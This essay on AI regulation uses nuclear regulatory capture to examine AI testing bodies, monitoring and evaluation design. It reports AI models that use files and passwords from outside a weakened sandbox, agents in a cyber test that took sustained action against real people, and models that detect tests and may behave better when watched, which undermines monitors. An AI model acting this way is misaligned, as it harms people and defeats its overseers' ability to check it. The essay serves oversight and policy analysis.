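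Publishing a framework makes a company easier to criticize if it breaks its promises, and lets researchers compare frameworks. But a framework resembles a licensee's description of its own safety programme. An outsider can see that a company promises to test for biological weapons, but would need the test records to know how hard the testers tried.

AI regulators and developers hire from the same small pool of experts, which makes Kwak's cultural capture more likely. For example, after finishing their work on *Trust but Verify*, one writer joined Anthropic, a member of the advisory group joined OpenAI, and another writer moved to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under the law. These moves don't prove that anyone's judgement was biased.

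### The federal testing framework

On 2 June 2026 Donald Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency (NSA) administers the benchmarks, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026).

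Under the order, the government gets up to 30 days with a covered model before the developer gives other trusted partners early access. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Here, unlike in the EU and California, public officials write the test. Because it is classified, developers can't train a model on its questions, but outsiders also can't tell whether the test is any good. The benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so the government needs evidence from elsewhere about other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

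The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The legal journal Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have created one without a statute. But ten days after he signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most advanced models, which forced the company to withdraw them. They returned on 1 July.

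The news site Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the government's decision arbitrary. It says Amazon apparently reported a way around a model's safeguards, and the government then acted without running a formal test or agreeing on a threshold for what was too dangerous.

OpenAI was more cautious with its next release. On 26 June it gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying that the government had asked it to start this way. The government reportedly approved a wider launch on 8 July. OpenAI said it had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand. Its statement, quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, does not mention any tests by the government.

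The administration finished the details of the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish them. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) writes that this leaves unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two articles are not independent. The center often criticizes Trump, but it accepted that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate.

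"De facto licensing" is a fair description of what happened in June and July, because the government led two developers to change their plans. It differs from nuclear licensing, in which the NRC has powers that Congress gave it, publishes its criteria and generally has to justify backfits. In Japan, NISA had strong grounds to act against TEPCO and didn't, whereas US officials, if Transformer's account is right, blocked a model without first establishing how dangerous it was. That would show they were willing to refuse a developer, but it would be little evidence of their ability to evaluate one.

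### The Commerce Department's testing centre

The US government also has a small body of specialists who test models, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which until recently was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its tests are voluntary. According to the James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposes new licensing powers, Anthropic and OpenAI have given the center models before release since 2024, and many other leading developers later agreed to do the same. The institute argues that a few weeks of early access would give the government time to find threats without any new law.

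CAISSI has little money and no permanent director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The NRC's budget is 97 times CAISSI's. The NRC needs more money because it also licenses and inspects a whole industry, but $10 million is still very little for checking several of the world's richest companies. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute now runs it as acting director.

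The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, which were one of the few ways outsiders could compare a developer's claims with someone else's results. Congress began asking in August why the centre had stopped.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Critics told the Associated Press that politics could affect the centre's findings, or that officials might soften them to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money, and both outcomes are possible. In June, the House science committee passed a bill to establish the centre in law, which would make it harder for a president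 to abolish, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

OpenAI was among those asking for more money and support for the centre. This suggests that the company was not trying to avoid scrutiny, though a tester that cannot stop a release threatens a developer less than a regulator does. In September Trump asked developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. His administration has not said how it will check that they comply.

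### The British institute and its access to models

The UK's AI Security Institute, a directorate of the British science ministry, has more experience than any other public tester. The government set it up in November 2023. It writes its own tests and publishes Inspect, software for running them that institutes in other countries also use. The institute has found dozens of weaknesses in models before their release, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

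The institute cannot make a developer hand over a model, however. In September 2026, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked developers to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. A delay that long, caused in this case by a foreign government, can matter a great deal if a company plans to release a model within weeks. A British law could require developers to share models, but it might be difficult to enforce against American companies if their government objected.

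The institute's work on monitoring shows what it can learn when it has access. Companies increasingly use AI models as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Often a second model monitors the agent and is meant to stop it before it does harm. The monitor reads the agent's actions, the reasoning it writes while planning them, or both. Monitoring works less well if the agent leaves important steps out of that reasoning, or behaves differently when it detects signs of being monitored.

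In May 2026 the institute predicted that several of the conditions that make monitoring possible would get worse, and it then tracked them in its tests of models before release. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". This is valuable because the institute made its prediction before testing it, and the companies whose models it tested had no control over the conclusion. But its staff needed access to the models before release and to the models' reasoning. A developer that stopped providing either would end this kind of research on its models.

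The institute's own tests have also caused a problem that the NRC does not face when it checks a calculation. In August the institute reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had used their internet access to take sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. It paused its riskiest cyber tests. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute then tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered the design of the tests. By 1 October it could resume most of its evaluations. The institute deserves credit for publishing the incident, because it depends on developers' goodwill and had reason to fear looking careless.

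Even a skilled tester who sees only the finished model can miss a great deal. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, so harm could occur before the test. The risk also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Finally, the model may recognize that it is being tested. Apollo, a British testing company, wants evaluators to work inside developers with the same access as employees. It has a commercial interest in the argument because it is trying to become such an evaluator, but the first two reasons are hard to dispute.

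### The evidence on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2, its November 2026 model, as low. In one of the tests behind this rating, reported by Help Net Security, Anthropic put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computer environment) and recorded how often it used passwords or files from outside the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5.

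Both the rating and these figures come from Anthropic, the developer, which designed the test, ran it and decided what counted as a failure. The figure for Mythos 5 is some evidence of honesty, since it reflects badly on a model the company had sold. But readers can't tell from the percentages how Anthropic chose the scenarios or how many times it revised them.

The outside evidence concerns whether the model recognizes tests. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and acknowledged that this made its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Britain's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version, which considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). This is the best-supported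 of the claims because two organizations with different interests found the same problem.

It also weakens the others. Suppose testers run 1,000 scenarios and the model suspects a test in 960 of them. If it might behave better when it is suspicious, only the other 40 are good evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Even if all 40 go well, the testers can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate in such cases is below about 3/40, or 7.5 percent. With 1,000 unsuspected scenarios, the limit would be 0.3 percent. This is a cautious way to read the results, because a model can suspect a test without changing what it does. But the low-risk rating still depends mainly on Anthropic's judgement, and the outside test is a reason to be less sure of it.

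### When developers set the state of the art

A duty to follow the state of the art can become circular if the companies under that duty also decide what the state of the art is. Suppose three developers spend 20, 10 and 5 days trying to draw out a model's dangerous abilities. If the state of the art means the best current practice, the second and third companies have to do more, but the first has no duty to improve. If the first then cuts its testing to 8 days to release a model sooner, the standard falls to 10 days. It has to add two days to comply, but can still do half as much testing as before.

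Requiring 20 days of testing would prevent this, but the rule would soon become outdated. Future models might need 60 days, or a new method might take only two. This is a good reason for the Code to use a standard that can change.

There is evidence that the Code started close to what developers already did. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compared the safety measures proposed during drafting with companies' own documents, and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. The paper aimed to inform the discussion between regulators and developers, and did not assess compliance. Its finding is partly reassuring, because companies are more likely to keep promises they know how to keep. But it also means that much of the Code consists of things leading developers had already said they would do, although companies with weaker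 practices would still have to catch up.

Other documents pass the same practices along. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for developers to adapt. It draws mainly on the EU Code, and also on SB 53 and a survey of what developers' existing policies had in common. A company that copies it would add one more example of the same practices. METR was aware of this danger and wrote that it did not consider its example state of the art. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects that the Code may influence what other countries ask of developers, so any weakness in the Code could spread.

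The NRC faced a similar difficulty when it judged NEI 13-10 partly by an earlier NEI guide. Its staff could still object because they had their own view of which equipment mattered for safety. Public testers can do the same for AI if they develop methods that no company uses yet. For example, if the British institute showed that five attempts revealed an ability that one attempt had missed, a developer would struggle to call a single attempt the state of the art.

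Public bodies have begun to write guidance on how to evaluate AI models. A network of institutes from nine countries and the EU completed its first such guidance in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The AI Office could judge a developer's tests against guidance like this instead of relying on other developers for comparison.

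Britain's AI Security Institute also plans to work out best practice for developing AI safely together with the developers. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the results could later inform formal standards, and that the institute is not trying to impose requirements. The institute needs the developers' help because they know the most about how they train and control their models. But a developer that dislikes a proposed practice can decline to adopt it, and then argue that it is not the state of the art because nobody follows it.

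## Which nuclear lessons apply to AI regulation

Researchers were comparing AI with nuclear technology well before most of today's AI rules and testing bodies existed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that try to draw lessons from the comparison. Many of them concern weapons, arms races and treaties. A newer group concerns how a country should regulate AI safety at home, and usually draws on aviation, medicines and finance as well as nuclear power.

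Writers in this newer group want developers to anticipate dangers and decide beforehand how much risk is acceptable. Several want a single outside regulator with a clear mandate and technical experts on staff, and oversight throughout a model's development, testing and use. Others look to the nuclear industry's system for reporting incidents or to nuclear liability law, which typically makes the operator liable for an accident up to a limit and requires it to carry insurance.

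Hatz finds this group "quite optimistic" that AI regulation can build on proven frameworks. The nuclear cases are less encouraging, because regulators that had most of these things on paper still failed. One popular proposal, "affirmative safety", would make developers demonstrate that certain risks are below a set limit, but this does little good unless someone else can check the demonstration. Nuclear licensees already have to argue that their plants are safe, and TEPCO estimated that a tsunami would exceed Fukushima Daiichi's design height only about once in 10,000 years.

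Critics often reject the whole comparison because AI and nuclear technology are so different. Hatz replies that it is also useful to learn which nuclear policies would not work for AI, and which did not work even for nuclear power.

### Continuous supervision

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes a law that would ban certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to government supervision. Officials could read internal documents, observe meetings and interview employees, and could choose how to respond, from informal advice to delaying a release or revoking a licence. Wills argues that fixed rules would soon be out of date, while officials who know a company well can adapt. In his full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he says governments should use supervision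 only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim.

Michael Bennett, in an essay on the web forum LessWrong, argues that each company should be supervised continuously by its own team. He thinks banking is a better model for this than the NRC's resident inspectors because officials can do most of the work remotely. In 2014, the US Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working full time on each of the eight largest banking groups. Bennett counts three to six US companies at the frontier of AI, so teams of the same size would need 45 to 120 people in total.

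The best reason for continuous supervision is that a model can be dangerous before its release, for instance if the developer uses it to help build the next model. An official who sees the model only in a pre-release test would be too late to prevent harm from that earlier use.

Supervisors would mostly examine how a company manages risk and would look more closely when something seemed wrong. For example, they might try to repeat a surprising test result. This approach could miss bad evidence that looks normal, as Chubu's earthquake data for Hamaoka did to specialists for years. Supervisors should therefore also make some detailed checks at random.

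Bennett concedes that supervision tends to make capture worse. Officials have a lot of discretion, spend much of their time with the company's staff and often work in confidence. Wills adds that developers can pay far more than the government. The remedies Bennett takes from Wills's work on banking include:

- moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years;
- making them wait several years before they can work for a company they supervised;
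- examining the same question at several companies at once;
- dividing the work among agencies with overlapping duties;
- having outsiders review the supervisors' work;
- giving someone the job of arguing the opposite case.

The nuclear cases support some of these measures more than others. In 2001 the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors the same questions about cracked nozzles. The answers and later inspections gave its staff strong grounds to insist on an early shutdown at Davis-Besse, though they agreed to wait. Overlapping agencies worked less well in Japan, where it was often unclear whether NISA or the NSC was responsible for a problem. Rotation also has a drawback, because a supervisor who leaves takes away years of knowledge about the company.

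Most of these remedies are meant to keep officials willing to challenge a company, but they do much less to help officials find what the company has left out of its evidence.

### Public testers and private certifiers

In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing systems, nearly all American, to work out who should test advanced AI. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where an accident could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, companies' claims were expensive to verify and the information was sensitive. They also did more in markets with only a few large companies.

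Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Under government oversight, private auditors could run simpler benchmarks and check a company's management and security.

Cybersecurity at US nuclear plants is one of the nine systems, and it ranked among those with the most public involvement. The NRC judges compliance there, but the industry wrote NEI 13-10, the guide that sorts a plant's devices by how much protection they need. The industry can therefore decide much of what the regulator looks at, even when the public role is strong. Stein and colleagues did not measure whether any of the nine systems worked well, so their results are better evidence of how governments divide this work than of how they should divide it.

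One very rough estimate is that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the United States would need hundreds of people to audit AI. The US Commerce Department's testing centre has $10 million a year. At the NRC's rate of $337 an hour, an employee who spends 1,481 hours a year on regulatory work costs about $500,000, including overheads. The centre's budget would pay for about 20 such people.

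Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that a government agency could regulate frontier AI well. He expects it to defer to the companies' expertise and to be slow to adopt new technology, and he thinks Congress might underfund it. He proposes instead that a government commission license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer could choose one of these bodies to audit it every year. In return, nobody could sue the developer for harm caused by users' misuse of its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

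If a private body ignored violations, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose this protection. That gives a careful developer a good reason to avoid a lax certifier. But the penalty may be too severe to use. If one body certified four of the five largest developers, revoking its licence would expose all four to lawsuits because of misconduct at one of them, and the commission would face heavy pressure not to act.

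Developers would also choose their own examiners. Stein and colleagues point out that auditors chosen by the companies they audit have a reason to be lenient, because they want to be chosen again. Ball suggests requiring examiners to sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many come from the industry. This would reduce personal conflicts of interest, but a private body would still need to attract developers.

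### The mock attackers of 2004

The US nuclear industry once chose the people who tested its security. The NRC specifies the number, training and weapons of the attackers that plants must be able to defend against, and it tests the plants with mock attacks. Until 2001 the mock attackers were often guards from the same plant or other plants. Pilot exercises after the attacks of 11 September 2001 showed that these guards did not always attack as well as a trained force would.

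In December 2003 the NRC decided that the industry should supply a trained force that met the agency's standards. NEI gave the contract to Wackenhut in June 2004. According to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, Wackenhut already guarded 30 of the country's 64 plants. POGO called the contract "a blatant conflict of interest" because Wackenhut would test its own guards at many plants.

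In *Preliminary Observations on Efforts to Improve Security at Nuclear Power Plants*, Wells (2004) of GAO, Congress's audit agency, told Congress that the contract raised questions about the attackers' independence. He also described a mock attack at an Energy Department site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in June 2003, in which Wackenhut's guards scored unusually well. The department's inspector general found signs that they might have cheated, perhaps in many tests since the mid-1980s. The guards had allegedly studied the attack plans beforehand and disabled the sensors that recorded when they were shot.

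The NRC could instead have accepted the Energy Department's written offer to supply the mock attackers. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006), NRC staff left the offer out of the paper they gave the commissioners. The chairman and two commissioners did not recall hearing about it. The offer had a drawback too, because the department would probably have hired a Wackenhut subsidiary, though one that guarded no nuclear power plants.

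After the complaints, NEI promised that the attackers' manager would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive, not to the head of its guards. It also promised to recruit from plants that used other security companies, and that nobody would attack the plant where they normally worked. The inspector general considered these steps reasonable but noted that they were voluntary and the NRC could not enforce them. Nobody could guarantee that the attackers and the guards never shared information.

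The arrangement did have safeguards. NRC inspectors chose the targets, approved the attack plans and watched the exercises, and the inspector general thought these checks appeared sufficient to detect irregularities. One commissioner also pointed out that the old system, in which a plant's own guards could play the attackers, had created a worse conflict of interest.

A developer that tests its own model is in much the same position as a plant under the old system, except that usually no inspector is watching. Hiring an outside evaluator, as developers may do under the EU Code, is closer to the Wackenhut contract. In both cases a public body could take over the parts of the job that the NRC kept, by choosing which dangerous abilities to test, approving the plan and watching the test. This would cost less than building a full testing team, which for the NRC would have meant hiring 40 people.

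The nuclear industry also opposed a single permanent force of mock attackers because they might become more skilled than the attackers plants were required to repel. AI developers could easily make a similar argument about their testers. The argument has some logic, since a plant doesn't have to be able to defeat an army, but it also gives the company under test a reason to ask for weaker testers. A regulator should therefore decide in advance how skilled the testers have to be, and should not base that decision on what the industry finds convenient. The NRC appeared, in GAO's view, to have changed the required level of threat to suit what the industry considered feasible to defend against (Congressional Research Service, 2006).

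### Set the requirement before accepting a method

NRC staff could judge the industry's guide to station blackout because they had already done their own research and published a draft guide. After Fukushima, NEI presented its plan for portable equipment before the NRC had written its order. The NRC then accepted a guide that did not settle how large a flood the equipment had to survive, and in 2019 the commissioners voted not to add a general requirement on this.

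An AI regulator should likewise decide what result would be dangerous before it looks at a developer's test. Suppose a developer proposes to give its model a dangerous task 30 times and call the model safe if it fails every time. Thirty straight failures would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the model succeeds less than about 10 percent of the time. If the regulator has already set a limit of 1 percent, its staff will see that the test needs about 300 attempts. If they accept the 30-attempt test first, they have in effect set a limit of about 10 percent, perhaps without noticing.

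Nobody knows what the limit should be for most AI dangers, but even a provisional limit gives the regulator something to revise, as France's blackout requirements did after the Blayais flood.

The regulator should also accept a test method only for a fixed period, such as a year. It can be hard for the NRC to withdraw an endorsed guide because doing so may count as a backfit. If acceptance expires by default, the regulator can let an old method lapse without having to justify dropping it, and a developer that wants to keep the method has to make the case for it.

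### State exceptions in public

In 2005 NEI corrected two passages in its guide to licence renewal after NRC staff objected, and the final endorsement no longer mentioned them. The NRC's 2017 letter on NEI 13-10 is more useful to outsiders, because it explains what the staff objected to and why.

An AI regulator that accepts a developer's tests should publish what it objected to, even if the developer has since fixed the problem. It might write that it accepts the company's cyber tests but not its biology tests, because the testers allowed the model only one attempt at each biology task. Other developers could then correct the same mistake, and outside researchers could judge whether the regulator had missed anything.

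Some details would help people misuse a model, so the regulator could not publish everything. It could name the subject and the type of fault without printing the test questions. Too much secrecy also does harm. The NRC kept its post-2001 security measures secret, and NISA never told Japanese operators about them. The US testing framework of 2026 is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials have any objections.

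### Repeat some of the tests

The NRC caught problems when its staff could do their own analysis. The NRA did not rerun Chubu's earthquake simulations, and a whistleblower had to expose how the company had selected from them.

This lesson is easier to apply to AI than to nuclear power in one respect, because a public tester with access to a model can repeat a test on it, whereas nobody can cause a reactor meltdown to check an accident calculation. The obstacles are getting access, computing power and staff who can interpret the results.

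Test results are hard to interpret because a model does not give the same answer every time. Suppose a developer reports that its model completed a dangerous task twice in 100 attempts, and the regulator counts six in 100 in its own test. With so few attempts, even this threefold difference could easily be due to chance. If the results were 20 and 60 in 1,000, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, and the regulator should ask how the two tests differed. An official who doesn't understand this might wrongly accuse a company of dishonesty or dismiss a real warning.

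Repeating tests also creates a security risk. Wills warns that hackers may target supervisors to get companies' information. Bennett suggests having officials run tests that require access to a model's inner workings at the developer's offices, so they never have to take a copy of the model away.

### Look at every run

At Hamaoka, the NRA saw only the simulations that Chubu chose to submit. AI developers can also choose what regulators see, by running a test with different instructions, tools and versions of a model and then reporting the result they prefer.

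Suppose a developer tries eight set-ups, and the model completes a dangerous task in 4, 6, 7, 9, 11, 12, 18 and 25 percent of attempts. The developer's danger threshold is 15 percent. If the developer accurately reports the median, 10 percent, the model passes. But someone who wants to misuse the model will look for the set-up that works best, so the important figure is 25 percent, and the model should fail.

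A regulator should get a list of planned tests before they begin and a record of every run afterwards, including those the developer abandoned. The testing software could send the records to the regulator automatically, so that the developer would not hold the only copy. Officials could then pick a few tests at random and check whether the developer's report matched the records, without having to read everything.

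This would add some cost for developers, and the records might contain trade secrets. It could also discourage researchers from trying unusual tests if they expect officials to treat each one as an admission of danger. The regulator could reduce this problem by separating early exploratory tests from those a developer relies on for release, as long as it can inspect both.

### Whistleblowers and records of meetings

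Employees know about tests that companies leave out of their reports. But Chubu's managers ignored internal complaints for years, and in an earlier case Japanese officials gave a whistleblower's name to TEPCO.

AI employees need a way to report directly to the regulator and a legal guarantee that a confidentiality agreement can't be used against them. Protecting their identity will be difficult, because if only eight people worked on a test, their employer could quickly guess who had complained about it. Regular random checks would help, because a request for the test's records would then not prove that anyone had complained.

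Regulators should also record their own contacts with companies. NRC staff wrote summaries of their meetings with the US industry in the 1980s, so we know what it asked for, including that the NRC not send a letter about blackout problems. NISA left no such record of its reviews of tsunami protection.

For AI, a useful record would list who met, which model they discussed, what the company requested and what officials agreed to. Keeping this record might make some conversations less frank, which would weaken supervision, since Bennett values informal contact as a source of early warnings. The regulator could delay publication or remove sensitive details, but outsiders should eventually be able to find out if a developer asked for an easier test and got one.

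### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear regulators have common measures of risk, such as the yearly chance of core damage. The estimates can be badly wrong, but engineers who disagree can usually find which assumption caused the difference. AI has no agreed measure. One developer may count how often a model completes a cyber attack while another asks experts whether a model would help a terrorist, and there is no sound way to convert one result into the other. Bennett sees the lack of a common measure as a reason to prefer flexible supervision over fixed rules. It also makes capture a concern, because a regulator without a clear standard can more easily come to accept a weak one.

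AI models also change much faster than reactors. Ball wrote in 2025 that developers were already updating some models almost weekly, while the NRC now reviews its guides every ten years. A regulator that examined every update the way the NRC examines licence amendments could not keep up, so it would have to let developers approve small changes themselves, as plant owners do under 10 CFR 50.59.

The guide NEI 96-07 let NRC licensees compare a new method with the previous version instead of the one in the plant's safety report, so small changes could add up unnoticed. Suppose an AI model completes a dangerous task 5 percent of the time, and each weekly update multiplies that rate by 1.02. Each update looks harmless compared with the one before, but after 50 of them the rate is 13.5 percent. Developers should compare each update with the last fully tested version.

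*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of particular models. This would avoid part of the problem, because the rules would still apply when a model changed or was replaced. The proposal fits the nuclear cases well, since many of the failures concerned how a company handled bad news rather than a particular machine. The regulator would still need to test individual models to find out whether the company's procedures worked.

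Having only a few leading developers makes close supervision affordable but gives each company more influence. If one of five developers stopped cooperating with a voluntary tester, the tester would lose much of its information about the industry. With so few companies to compare, it is harder to tell whether an unusual result at one of them is a warning or just reflects a different way of working.

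Governments also start from a weaker position with AI than they did with nuclear technology. Hatz notes that nuclear technology began under state control, while private companies have led the development of AI. The NRC inherited people and research from a government programme. Most countries would have to build that kind of expertise for AI while competing with developers for staff, so advice to "keep" a regulator's technical skills applies only where the regulator already has them.

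The most awkward difference is that a model may behave differently when it detects a test, whereas a steam generator vibrates the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. The guards at Oak Ridge are a closer comparison, if they did study the plans before the mock attack. Repeating a test may not expose this problem, because the model may recognize the second test too. Regulators will therefore also need evidence from ordinary use, such as records of what AI agents did inside the company.

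### The risk of rules that are too strict

The opposite worry is that AI regulation might copy the cost and delay of nuclear licensing. Bennett himself thinks the nuclear industry is arguably over-regulated compared with other industries, because nuclear accidents are so dramatic that politicians give them more attention than their cost alone would justify. Donald Trump made a stronger version of this argument in his 2025 order to rewrite the NRC's rules.

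Ball also worries that a single powerful regulator would give lawyers, doctors, teachers and the many other groups whose income AI threatens one place to lobby for restrictions. They might, for example, ask for a rule that a licensed professional must check an AI model's work. Such a rule could slow down useful products without making anyone safer. In Japan the main pressure on regulators was to do less, but an AI regulator could also face pressure to do more.

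The blackout rule cost nearly four times what the NRC had expected, which gives some support to people who worry about cost. But the NRC estimated that the rule also made blackouts much less likely to damage a reactor core, so it may still have been worth having.

Most lessons from the nuclear cases concern how a regulator checks evidence, and they do not require a strict limit on risk. A government could set a generous limit and still insist on seeing every test run. Keeping records and protecting whistleblowers would cost little compared with training a frontier model. Skilled public staff would cost more, though 120 supervisors at the NRC's rate would cost about $60 million a year.

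Public criteria would also protect developers from arbitrary decisions. If a requirement had been published before the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, officials could have tested the models against it, and the company could have cited it to contest the decision.

Copying the nuclear licensing process would make much less sense. Trump's order gives the NRC up to 18 months to decide on a new reactor, which is fast for a plant that may run for decades. An AI developer might replace a model several times in those 18 months. Regulators would do better to let routine model updates go ahead and save the full review for large increases in ability, as long as they can check a developer's claim that an update is routine.
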